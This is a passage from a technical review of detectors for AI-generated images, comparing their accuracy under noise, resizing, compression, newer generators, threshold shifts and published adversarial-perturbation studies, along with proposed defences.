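At the middle noise strength, the features of Stable Diffusion 1.5 images changed less than those of photographs, with an average similarity of 0.957 against 0.947. At the highest strength, the averages were 0.650 and 0.389. Only the weakest noise changed the features of every generator's images more than those of photographs, as expected, and even then detection of Stable Diffusion 1.5 images was barely better than chance.

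This may explain part of the disagreement over RIGID's performance. The original paper sets the noise strength at 0.05 but does not specify whether to add the noise before or after the usual rescaling of pixel values. Pandey tried both. Noise added after rescaling corresponds to a strength of about 0.011 on the pixel scale, close to the best value in the audit. On GenImage, this version caught 38.4 percent of generated images at a false positive rate of 5 percent, against 32.1 percent for noise added before rescaling. On their worst generators, the two versions caught only 11.2 and 7.2 percent, not far above the 5 percent expected from guessing.

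The work on RA-Det, whose retest of DIRE appears above, treats the same effect as universal. Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much further the features of generated images move under weak noise:

gap >= (s^2/n) (Delta - B sqrt(M/2))

up to terms that vanish faster than s^2. In this formula s is the length of the disturbance and n the number of pixel values. B is the largest sensitivity the feature network can have, and Delta is how much more sensitive it is close to training images than on photographs in general. M is a divergence that is small when the generator reproduces its training images. Delta cannot exceed B, so the bound is positive only if M is below 2. That in turn requires more than an eighth of the generator's output to fall within narrow clouds around its training images. Text-to-image models copy far less than that, so the bound gives no guarantee for them. It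 also applies only to weak noise, so it does not conflict with the reversals in the audit.

RA-Det avoids a fixed direction by training a network to find the most revealing disturbance and a classifier to interpret the result. With a training-free detector, the tester has to check the direction on each family of generators. Averaging detectors does not replace this check. RIGID and the AEROBLADE score fail on different generators, but in the audit their average reached 0.829, slightly below the 0.835 of the AEROBLADE score alone, because RIGID's score went in the wrong direction on Stable Diffusion images.

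### Images that have travelled through the web

Websites usually resize and recompress uploaded pictures. Pandey applied such changes to 300 photographs and 450 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wukong and Midjourney, then compared two detectors built on the same DINOv3 features. Déjà VAE-P compares each image with a copy reconstructed by an autoencoder. SimLBR uses only the image itself and was trained on 162,000 generated images.

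On unaltered images at a false positive rate of 5 percent, Déjà VAE-P detected 97.4 percent of generated images and SimLBR detected 90.0 percent. Shrinking the images to three quarters of their width lowered Déjà VAE-P's detection rate by only 2.7 points. Shrinking them and then saving them as JPEGs at quality 75 lowered it by 19.0 points, and enlarging them by half lowered it by 24.5. SimLBR's rate stayed between 87.3 and 91.8 percent throughout. The decoder's trace is tied to the exact grid of pixels it produced, so strong resizing removes the trace.

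Training on resized and compressed images recovered about half of the performance lost when images were enlarged. It did not help on Chameleon, where Déjà VAE-P detected 48.1 percent of the generated images, compared with 49.2 percent without this training. It also roughly doubled the false alarms on resized photographs.

The same weakness appears on Chameleon, whose images come from the web. Déjà VAE-P caught 75 percent of the generated images whose sides are multiples of 64 pixels, which are probably untouched. It caught 42 percent of those whose sides are not multiples of 8, which were almost certainly resized. SimLBR caught 87 and 83 percent of the same two groups. AEROBLADE caught 5.2 percent of Chameleon's generated images at a false positive rate of 5 percent, which is no better than flagging images at random. None of the autoencoders that Pandey tried on Chameleon restored the signal.

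Resizing the photographs can matter as much as resizing the generated images. Synthbuster's photographs are more than 4,000 pixels wide, so a fair test has to shrink or crop them to the size of the generated images. Pandey compared SimLBR with Déjà VAE-I, a version trained only on photographs and their copies that needs no copy at test time. With shrunken photographs, Déjà VAE-I scored 84.5 percent and SimLBR 80.3 percent. With full-resolution crops from the same photographs, Déjà VAE-I scored 68.2 percent and SimLBR 77.9 percent. The generated images and the detectors were the same in both tests.

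The compression format JPEG AI, an international standard since February 2025, may cause a different problem. It replaces JPEG's fixed arithmetic with a neural encoder and decoder, so every photograph in this format has passed through a network much like an image generator's decoder. In *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024) tested nine detectors that do not reconstruct images, leaving their thresholds unchanged. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 11 percent of the original photographs, 28 percent after compression to 1 bit per pixel, and 72 percent at 0.12 bits per pixel. The study did not include AEROBLADE. JPEG AI's decoder differs from those of image generators, but strong compression smooths photographs, and AEROBLADE often misclassifies smooth photographs as generated.

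### Current generators

Most of the tests above use generators from 2021 to 2023, and newer systems differ in ways that matter for reconstruction. Flow-matching models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 learn nearly straight paths from noise to image. The error in a DIRE-style round trip comes from curves in the path, so it should shrink for both real and generated images. Autoregressive generators predict an image piece by piece, as a language model predicts words. Many of them still use a final decoder, which could leave a trace, but a tester needs that decoder to find it. Companies such as OpenAI and Google have not released the decoders of their newest systems.

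Older detectors perform poorly on newer generators. *Fragile Reconstruction* describes versions of DIRE that were each trained on 80,000 images from ADM, Stable Diffusion 1.5, VQDM or FLUX. DIRE was nearly perfect at detecting images from the generator it had trained on, but significantly worse on unfamiliar designs such as FLUX.

The broadest comparison is in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, where Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues tested twenty published detectors on ten generators, keeping the detectors' original thresholds. The table shows the percentage accuracy of seven of these detectors on 100 real and 100 generated images per generator. FLUX.2 dates from 2025, and HiDream-O1 and GPT Image-2 date from 2026.

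| Detector | Reconstruction | SD 2.1 | SD 3 | FLUX.1 | FLUX.2 | HiDream-O1 | GPT Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEROBLADE | At test time | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| FIRE | At test time | 49.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| DDA | In training | 97.0 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 85.0 | 82.5 | 56.5 |
| D3 | None | 81.0 | 82.5 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 91.5 | 84.0 |
| SICA | None | 95.5 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 98.0 | 70.0 |
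| FerretNet | None | 50.5 | 49.0 | 93.5 | 87.0 | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| PROBE | None | 99.5 | 66.0 | 49.5 | 55.5 | 56.5 | 54.0 |

DDA trains on photographs and their autoencoder copies, a training set much like the aligned datasets of Rajan and colleagues. It did well on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and poorly on GPT Image-2. D3, which was trained on images from many generators, held up best across the row. Avoiding reconstruction does not protect a detector from failing on new generators, since PROBE, which does not use it, fell from 99.5 percent to about chance.

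FerretNet, which uses relations between neighbouring pixels, was oddly at chance on two older models but nearly perfect on the two newest. Hashmi and colleagues gave all images the same dimensions but do not say they matched compression, so differences in how the image sets were saved could explain this. They also summarise the table as a decline in the best available accuracy from 99.5 to 76 percent, which FerretNet's figures contradict.

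A second set of figures, also accuracy in percent, comes from *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026). B-Free, the classifier from the *Bias-Free Training Paradigm* paper, uses a diffusion model to make its generated training images from photographs. DeFake compares an image with a description of it, and SPAI learns the typical frequencies of photographs. Neither reconstructs images with a generator.

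| Generator | B-Free | B-Free, retrained | DeFake | SPAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 98.9 | 95.1 | 80.5 | 84.8 |
| FLUX | 78.8 | 92.5 | 85.8 | 71.1 |
| Seedream (ByteDance) | 96.9 | 95.1 | 69.5 | 72.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 92.9 | 95.2 | 69.1 | 60.3 |
| Z-Image (Alibaba) | 75.6 | 70.8 | 80.1 | 63.1 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 60.2 | 63.2 | 72.5 | 71.0 |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 72.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 62.9 |

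Training on rebuilt photographs transfers well to some closed systems and badly to others. No generator in the table was in the data used for retraining, and the newer training data raised B-Free's accuracy by almost 14 points on FLUX but by only 3 to 4 points on OpenAI's models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) also report in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* that existing detectors perform worse on images from GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2, including pictures that these systems only partly edited.

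Detectors that don't reconstruct the image fail on new generators too. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026, matched them with photographs of similar subjects and saved everything as JPEG. They tested 15 published detectors of this kind. Most had an accuracy near 50 percent, and no average precision exceeded 0.592. AIDE, for example, recognised 99.3 percent of the photographs but only 0.1 percent of the generated images. Grommelt and colleagues produced the same failure by compressing generated images, so the JPEG format of the test files may be partly responsible, along with the new generators.

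Retraining on 12,660 images from the benchmark raised an early GAN detector from 52.8 to 84.8 percent, and AIDE reached 87.1 percent. Both had trained on images from all 26 generators, so the results show that the images contain usable traces, but not that a detector will find them in images from a new generator. Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) tested this harder case in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*. They trained five classifiers on art from older latent diffusion models and tested them on 10,000 Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium images in the same ten styles. The classifiers mistook many of these images for human work but rarely labelled human art as AI-generated.

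There is some evidence that detectors that look only at the image now have the advantage, even on old latent diffusion models. In tests with the software toolkit *DetectZoo* (2026), AEROBLADE was 78.6 percent accurate on an early latent diffusion model, compared with 95.0 percent for a linear classifier on CLIP features and 95.3 percent for DRCT. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, argue that methods based on reconstruction error depend too much on the model used for reconstruction. Their detector, which combines fine texture, a view of the whole image and a written caption, scored at least 85.3 percent on each of ten unfamiliar generators, while the best earlier method scored 70.3 percent on its worst generator.

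Reconstruction with a current model can still separate real from generated images to some extent. Hashmi and colleagues inverted images with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and compared each with its reconstruction. A weighted mix of four similarity measures reached an AUROC of 0.885. Most of this came from CLIP similarity, which compares content and reached 0.855 alone. Squared pixel error reached 0.652 and LPIPS 0.597, so the measures that DIRE and AEROBLADE rely on separated the images poorly in this test.

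Better generators may make reconstruction error less useful for detection. Hashmi and colleagues counted how many of 3,000 Reddit images each generator failed to reproduce closely. They did not verify where the images came from. Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, failed on 1,116, while models from 2024 failed on only 55 to 79. If most of the images are real photographs, newer generators can closely reproduce almost any photograph, so a good reconstruction is poor evidence that an image is synthetic.

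### Keeping a threshold after the images change

The tester has to choose a detector's threshold without knowing which generator made the next image. A common procedure is to score a few thousand real photographs and set the threshold so that the detector misclassifies 5 percent of them as generated. The detector will then misclassify about 5 percent of new photographs from the same source, prepared in the same way. The procedure doesn't measure how many generated images the detector will catch, and the 5 percent rate is not reliable for photographs from another source or prepared differently.

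A threshold transfers if it keeps the same error rate on other images. AUROC does not measure this, because a detector can rank images almost perfectly within each of two collections and still need a different threshold for each, as LaRE2 did with images from BigGAN.

In the comparison of twenty detectors, AEROBLADE's published threshold put nearly every image in the same class, which produced the row of 50.0 percent results. On another 2,000 images in the same paper, AEROBLADE correctly classified exactly 778 of the 1,000 photographs and 778 of the 1,000 generated images, so its score does help distinguish the two, even though the published threshold did not. The equal counts suggest that the second test set the threshold at the median score of its images, which a tester could not know in practice.

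Processing also changes how many real photographs a fixed threshold flags. Pandey set thresholds on unaltered photographs, then applied them to new photographs saved as JPEGs at quality 75. The Déjà VAE detectors flagged 14.9 to 18.6 percent of these instead of the intended 5 percent, while SimLBR flagged between 3.7 and 5.7 percent. Image size had a smaller effect on Synthbuster. One threshold kept false alarms between 3.1 and 8.0 percent for photographs of almost every size, but Déjà VAE-I flagged 14.6 percent of the largest ones.

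The consequences depend on how rare generated images are. Suppose a website receives a million images a day, of which 10,000 are generated, and that the detectors perform as they did in Pandey's test on GenImage:

| Detector | False positive rate | Generated images caught | Photographs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEROBLADE | 5% | 5,680 | 49,500 | 10% |
| AEROBLADE | 1% | 2,510 | 9,900 | 20% |
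| SimLBR | 1% | 7,420 | 9,900 | 43% |

Even the best of these would flag more genuine photographs than generated ones, so its flags could justify a closer look at an image but not its removal. If the genuine photographs were slightly blurred, AEROBLADE's threshold for a 5 percent false positive rate would flag 48 percent of them, or about 475,000 a day.

When the goal is to certify real photographs, the more serious mistake is to certify a generated image. Hashmi and colleagues limit that mistake to 1 percent of generated images. At this setting, most of the detectors they compared, including OmniAID, could certify almost no real photographs, although OmniAID had classified 93.3 percent of the images correctly at its usual threshold. Their own method certifies an image only if no available generator can reproduce it closely, and otherwise declines to judge. On a scale where higher means harder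 to reproduce, it uses a threshold of 0.015 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.035 for FLUX.1, because the lower threshold would certify more than 1 percent of FLUX.1's images. The method must therefore be recalibrated for every new generator, and checking an image takes 11.7 seconds per generator.

Combining detectors works better than choosing one, provided that each detector's threshold stays stable. Pandey standardised the scores of Déjà VAE-P and SimLBR on real photographs and added them. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the sum detected 91.5 percent of the generated images in GenImage and 87.1 percent in Chameleon, compared with 85.3 and 84.0 percent for SimLBR alone. It flagged no more blurred photographs as generated than SimLBR did. Adding AEROBLADE's score to SimLBR's instead gave smaller gains on both benchmarks and none on Synthbuster, and this combination flagged 13 to 18 percent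 of blurred photographs.

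## Images altered on purpose to mislead the detector

Someone who wants a generated image to pass as a photograph can choose small pixel changes that push a detector's score across the threshold, whereas compression and resizing change it by accident. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Haoyang Jiang and colleagues measured how such deliberate changes affect DIRE, LaRE2 and AEROBLADE.

The researchers fitted each of the three detectors separately to images from four generators (ADM, Stable Diffusion 1.5, VQDM and FLUX), which gave 12 versions. For each generator, the test set contained 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 5,000 generated images. They altered both kinds of image to make the detector mistake each for the other, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 (usually written as 8/255).

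### With and without knowledge of the detector

In a white-box test, the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its weights and the diffusion model it uses. The accuracy of all 12 versions fell to nearly 0 percent in this test, meaning they labeled almost every photograph as generated and almost every generated image as real. Even with changes limited to 1/255, AEROBLADE was right only about 20 percent of the time.

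In a black-box test, the attacker has no access to the detector. Jiang and colleagues altered the images to mislead one detector, then tested them on another that used a different method and, in most cases, was trained on images from a different generator. The table shows the second detector's accuracy in percent.

| Images altered to mislead | Tested on DIRE | Tested on LaRE2 | Tested on AEROBLADE |
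|---|---|---|---|
| DIRE | | 50.4 | 50.0 |
| LaRE2 | 52.0 | | 50.0 |
| AEROBLADE | 49.3 | 49.9 | |

Each figure is an average over 16 pairs of training generators. In four pairs, the attacker and the detector used the same generator, which made the attack slightly easier than if the attacker had known nothing about the detector. DIRE also does much worse on unaltered images from generators it wasn't trained on, which may explain part of its drop in performance.

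Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy less. On FLUX images, DIRE kept about 85 percent accuracy and LaRE2 about 75 percent. The drop to 50 percent therefore depends on which pixels change and in which direction, as well as on how much they change.

Jiang and colleagues found that the detectors had an accuracy of 50 percent because they put all the altered images into one class, which is right half the time on a balanced set, and not because they were guessing. To see which class each detector defaults to, the researchers tested it on images of pure noise. AEROBLADE classified all of them as real, and the DIRE version trained on ADM classified all of them as generated. If altered images have the same effect, AEROBLADE would miss altered generated images, while that version of DIRE would catch them but also flag every altered photograph as generated.

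### Why a small change is enough

Jiang and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to a weak signal, since the detector relies on the small difference between an image and its reconstruction. An attacker limited to changes of 8/255 can turn a pixel value of 100 into anything from 92 to 108. If LatentTracer's errors in the AEDR experiments are mean squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1, an image and its reconstruction typically differ by about 2.5 brightness levels for Stable Diffusion 2 and less than one for FLUX, so the attacker can change each pixel by several times as much.

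To measure the effect, they computed

rho(x) = ||phi(x') - phi(x)|| / ||phi(x)||

where x' is the altered image and phi is whatever the detector extracts from an image, such as DIRE's error map. A value of 1 means that the alteration changed the residual by as much as the residual itself. For DIRE the average was about 0.9 on every generator, for photographs and generated images alike. LaRE2 had lower values.

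With AEROBLADE, it is easier for an attacker to make a generated image look real than to make a photograph look generated. Making a generated image look real means raising its reconstruction error, which has no upper limit, while making a photograph look generated means lowering an error that cannot fall below zero.

The ratio probably understates the problem, because most of a residual depends on how complex the picture is and only a small part on where the picture came from. The ratio also covers only reconstruction detectors, so it cannot show that they are more sensitive than other detectors.

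### Adversarial training and purification

Adversarial training adds altered images with their correct labels to the training set. AEROBLADE has nothing to train, so Jiang and colleagues tried this defence only on DIRE and LaRE2. The table gives accuracy in percent after adversarial training.

| Generator | DIRE, unaltered | DIRE, altered | LaRE2, unaltered | LaRE2, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
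| ADM | 64.4 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 23.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 27.9 |
| VQDM | 76.4 | 3.4 | 75.5 | 38.5 |
| FLUX | 85.6 | 0.0 | 98.1 | 90.3 |

DIRE lost accuracy on ordinary images and barely improved on altered ones. LaRE2 did well on FLUX but was still worse than guessing on the other three generators. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference between the detectors to LaRE2's lower rho. Another possible reason is that LaRE2's classifier also receives the image itself.

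The test of DIRE also used a weak version of adversarial training. Running the diffusion model throughout training takes too much computation, so the team altered stored error maps instead of the images. This shortcut failed, but full adversarial training might do better.

Purification adds some noise to a suspect image and removes it with a diffusion model, in the hope of removing the alteration too. Jiang and colleagues used the generator that had made the images and tried five noise levels, from 1 to 10 percent of the full schedule. Accuracy stayed near 50 percent in most settings. Purification also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, to 62.8 percent for DIRE, 51.1 for LaRE2 and 53.8 for AEROBLADE. This is to be expected, because a purified photograph has passed through a generator and carries the traces used to detect generated images.

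### How realistic the conditions are

A white-box test is a worst case for most security software, but it is close to the normal case for AEROBLADE, as Demchenko and colleagues point out. The detector consists mainly of a public autoencoder, which anyone who generates an image with an open model already has. If companies published the autoencoders of their closed models to help detection, as Ricker and colleagues suggested, people trying to avoid detection would get them too. DIRE and LaRE2 are less exposed because their operators can keep the trained classifier private.

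Altering both genuine and generated images is less realistic, because a person spreading fake pictures has no reason to alter genuine photographs, although someone trying to discredit a genuine photograph might. Demchenko and colleagues, two of whom created AEROBLADE, altered only the generated images. The AUROCs of AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD all fell to 0.5 or below with limits of 3/255 or 4/255. Images altered to mislead one autoencoder also misled detectors that used another. The test was small, but sampling error cannot explain falls this large.

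RDD held up best against these alterations. Its check on the latent code is of little use on unaltered Midjourney images, but it became more useful as the alterations grew, because they made the images less like those the denoiser was trained on. Combining signals that an attacker must change in different directions may therefore make a detector harder to mislead, though Demchenko and colleagues leave defences to future work.

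Pictures on the web usually go through further processing, which might remove the alterations. In the same study, light JPEG compression (quality 90) helped the detectors slightly. Stronger compression hurt the detectors more than it weakened the alterations.

It is less clear whether people would notice the changes. Demchenko and colleagues call theirs imperceptible, but at 3/255 the LPIPS distance from the original was between 0.24 and 0.38. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) measured an average LPIPS distance of 0.09 at 8/255 and 0.40 at 32/255 in *RAID*, a benchmark of altered images, and do not use the word "imperceptible" for their images. LPIPS values depend on the network used, so those from different studies may not be comparable.

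### Detectors that do not reconstruct the image

Detectors that look only at the image are no safer against an attacker who has full access to them. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked seven, including two DRCT classifiers, which use reconstructions only in training. Under the same 8/255 limit, the attack lowered every AUROC to 0.03 or less. As in *Fragile Reconstruction*, the attack altered both real and generated images, and the detectors then almost always rated a real image as more likely to be generated than a generated one.

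When an attacker has no access to the target detector, whether the attack works depends partly on the design of the detectors. Images altered to mislead one CLIP-based detector also misled the other CLIP-based detectors, but hardly affected two convolutional networks, whose AUROCs stayed at 0.93 or above. The transfer of attacks among DIRE, LaRE2 and AEROBLADE fits this pattern if the three count as one family, since they all depend on a small reconstruction residual.

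An attacker can overcome these differences by altering images to mislead several detectors at once. When Eddoubi and colleagues altered images against six of their seven detectors, the AUROC of the seventh fell to between 0.05 and 0.45. They then tested five newer detectors on images altered to mislead all seven. The table shows the AUROCs at 8/255.

| Detector | Unaltered images | Altered images |
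|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| D3 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.52 |

AIDE and D3 still ranked the images better than chance, but OmniAID did worse than chance. Random noise lowered the AUROC of the original seven detectors by 10 to 16 percent, depending on its strength, so AIDE's 15.5 percent drop is not much worse than noise might cause. Some detectors that do not use reconstruction thus did better than DIRE, LaRE2 and AEROBLADE did in the black-box test. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different images and measures, and none of the seven detectors used to make the altered images reconstructs images at test time.

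Resizing and compression by websites do not remove this threat either. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) tested four detectors of this kind against an attacker with no access to the detector under test. The average AUROC fell from 0.875 on unaltered images to about zero under the strongest attack. It was still only 0.015 after the team shrank the altered images to 75 percent of their size and compressed them at JPEG quality 50.

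They also tested HIVE, a commercial detector, on 200 images. Its average AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.766, and its TPR at 5% FPR fell from 99 to 30 percent. HIVE's staff confirmed the result. On the Chameleon images, HIVE still detected 82 percent of the altered generated images at its recommended threshold, and the larger problem was that it flagged altered photographs as generated.

### Defences for other detectors

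Adversarial training also fails for detectors that don't use reconstruction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, applied it to six detectors, and accuracy stayed around 50 percent or lower on both altered and unaltered images. Accuracy did not collapse in this way when they trained a network with the same design to tell dogs from cats. Alterations of the same size also shifted the network's internal features more in the real-or-generated task than in the dog-or-cat task.

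These results suggest that a weak reconstruction residual does not fully explain the vulnerability. Small pixel changes cannot alter the shapes that distinguish a dog from a cat, but a good synthetic image may differ from a photograph only in faint traces, which such changes can alter. Any detector that relies on these traces would then be vulnerable, including those that measure them by reconstruction.

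Zhang and colleagues propose TRIM, which leaves the detector unchanged but reverses its classification when its confidence is abnormally high or low, or when mild blurring, cropping and flipping change its output a great deal. They report that TRIM beats the best existing defence by 33.9 percent on images from ProGAN and 28.9 percent on GenImage. TRIM would probably work poorly with AEROBLADE, because blur alone causes that detector to classify many photographs as generated.

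A more robust feature network gives partial protection. Mavali and colleagues replaced the CLIP network in UniversalFakeDetect with RobustCLIP, a version further trained so that small pixel changes barely affect its features. Under the strongest attack, the AUROC rose from almost zero to 0.722 in their results table (0.757 in their text). On unaltered images, the AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.844. With RobustCLIP, the detector still caught only 30% of the altered generated images at a 5% false positive rate.

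Attackers can also change what a picture shows instead of adding faint noise. In *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors on images whose content had been adjusted to mislead a classifier. FIRE, which relies on reconstruction, scored 50.0 percent, and D3 scored highest, at 81.9 percent. But FIRE was also at chance on unaltered images from most newer generators in Hashmi and colleagues' comparison, and D3 scored 80.8 percent on unaltered images from the same collection. These scores may therefore be due more to unfamiliar generators than to the deliberate changes.

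The same caution applies to their defence, which raised D3's accuracy on the altered images to 97.2 percent. It adds statistics on how often extreme values occur among an image's frequencies, and features from the image's noise. The training set also included unaltered images from the collection used in the test, which the original D3 had not seen. This cannot explain the whole improvement, because versions with simpler statistics reached only 79 to 85 percent. When Shahjahan and colleagues then designed images to match the new statistics, a detector with this defence lost about 30 percent of its recall, the share of generated images it catches. They describe that experiment as preliminary.
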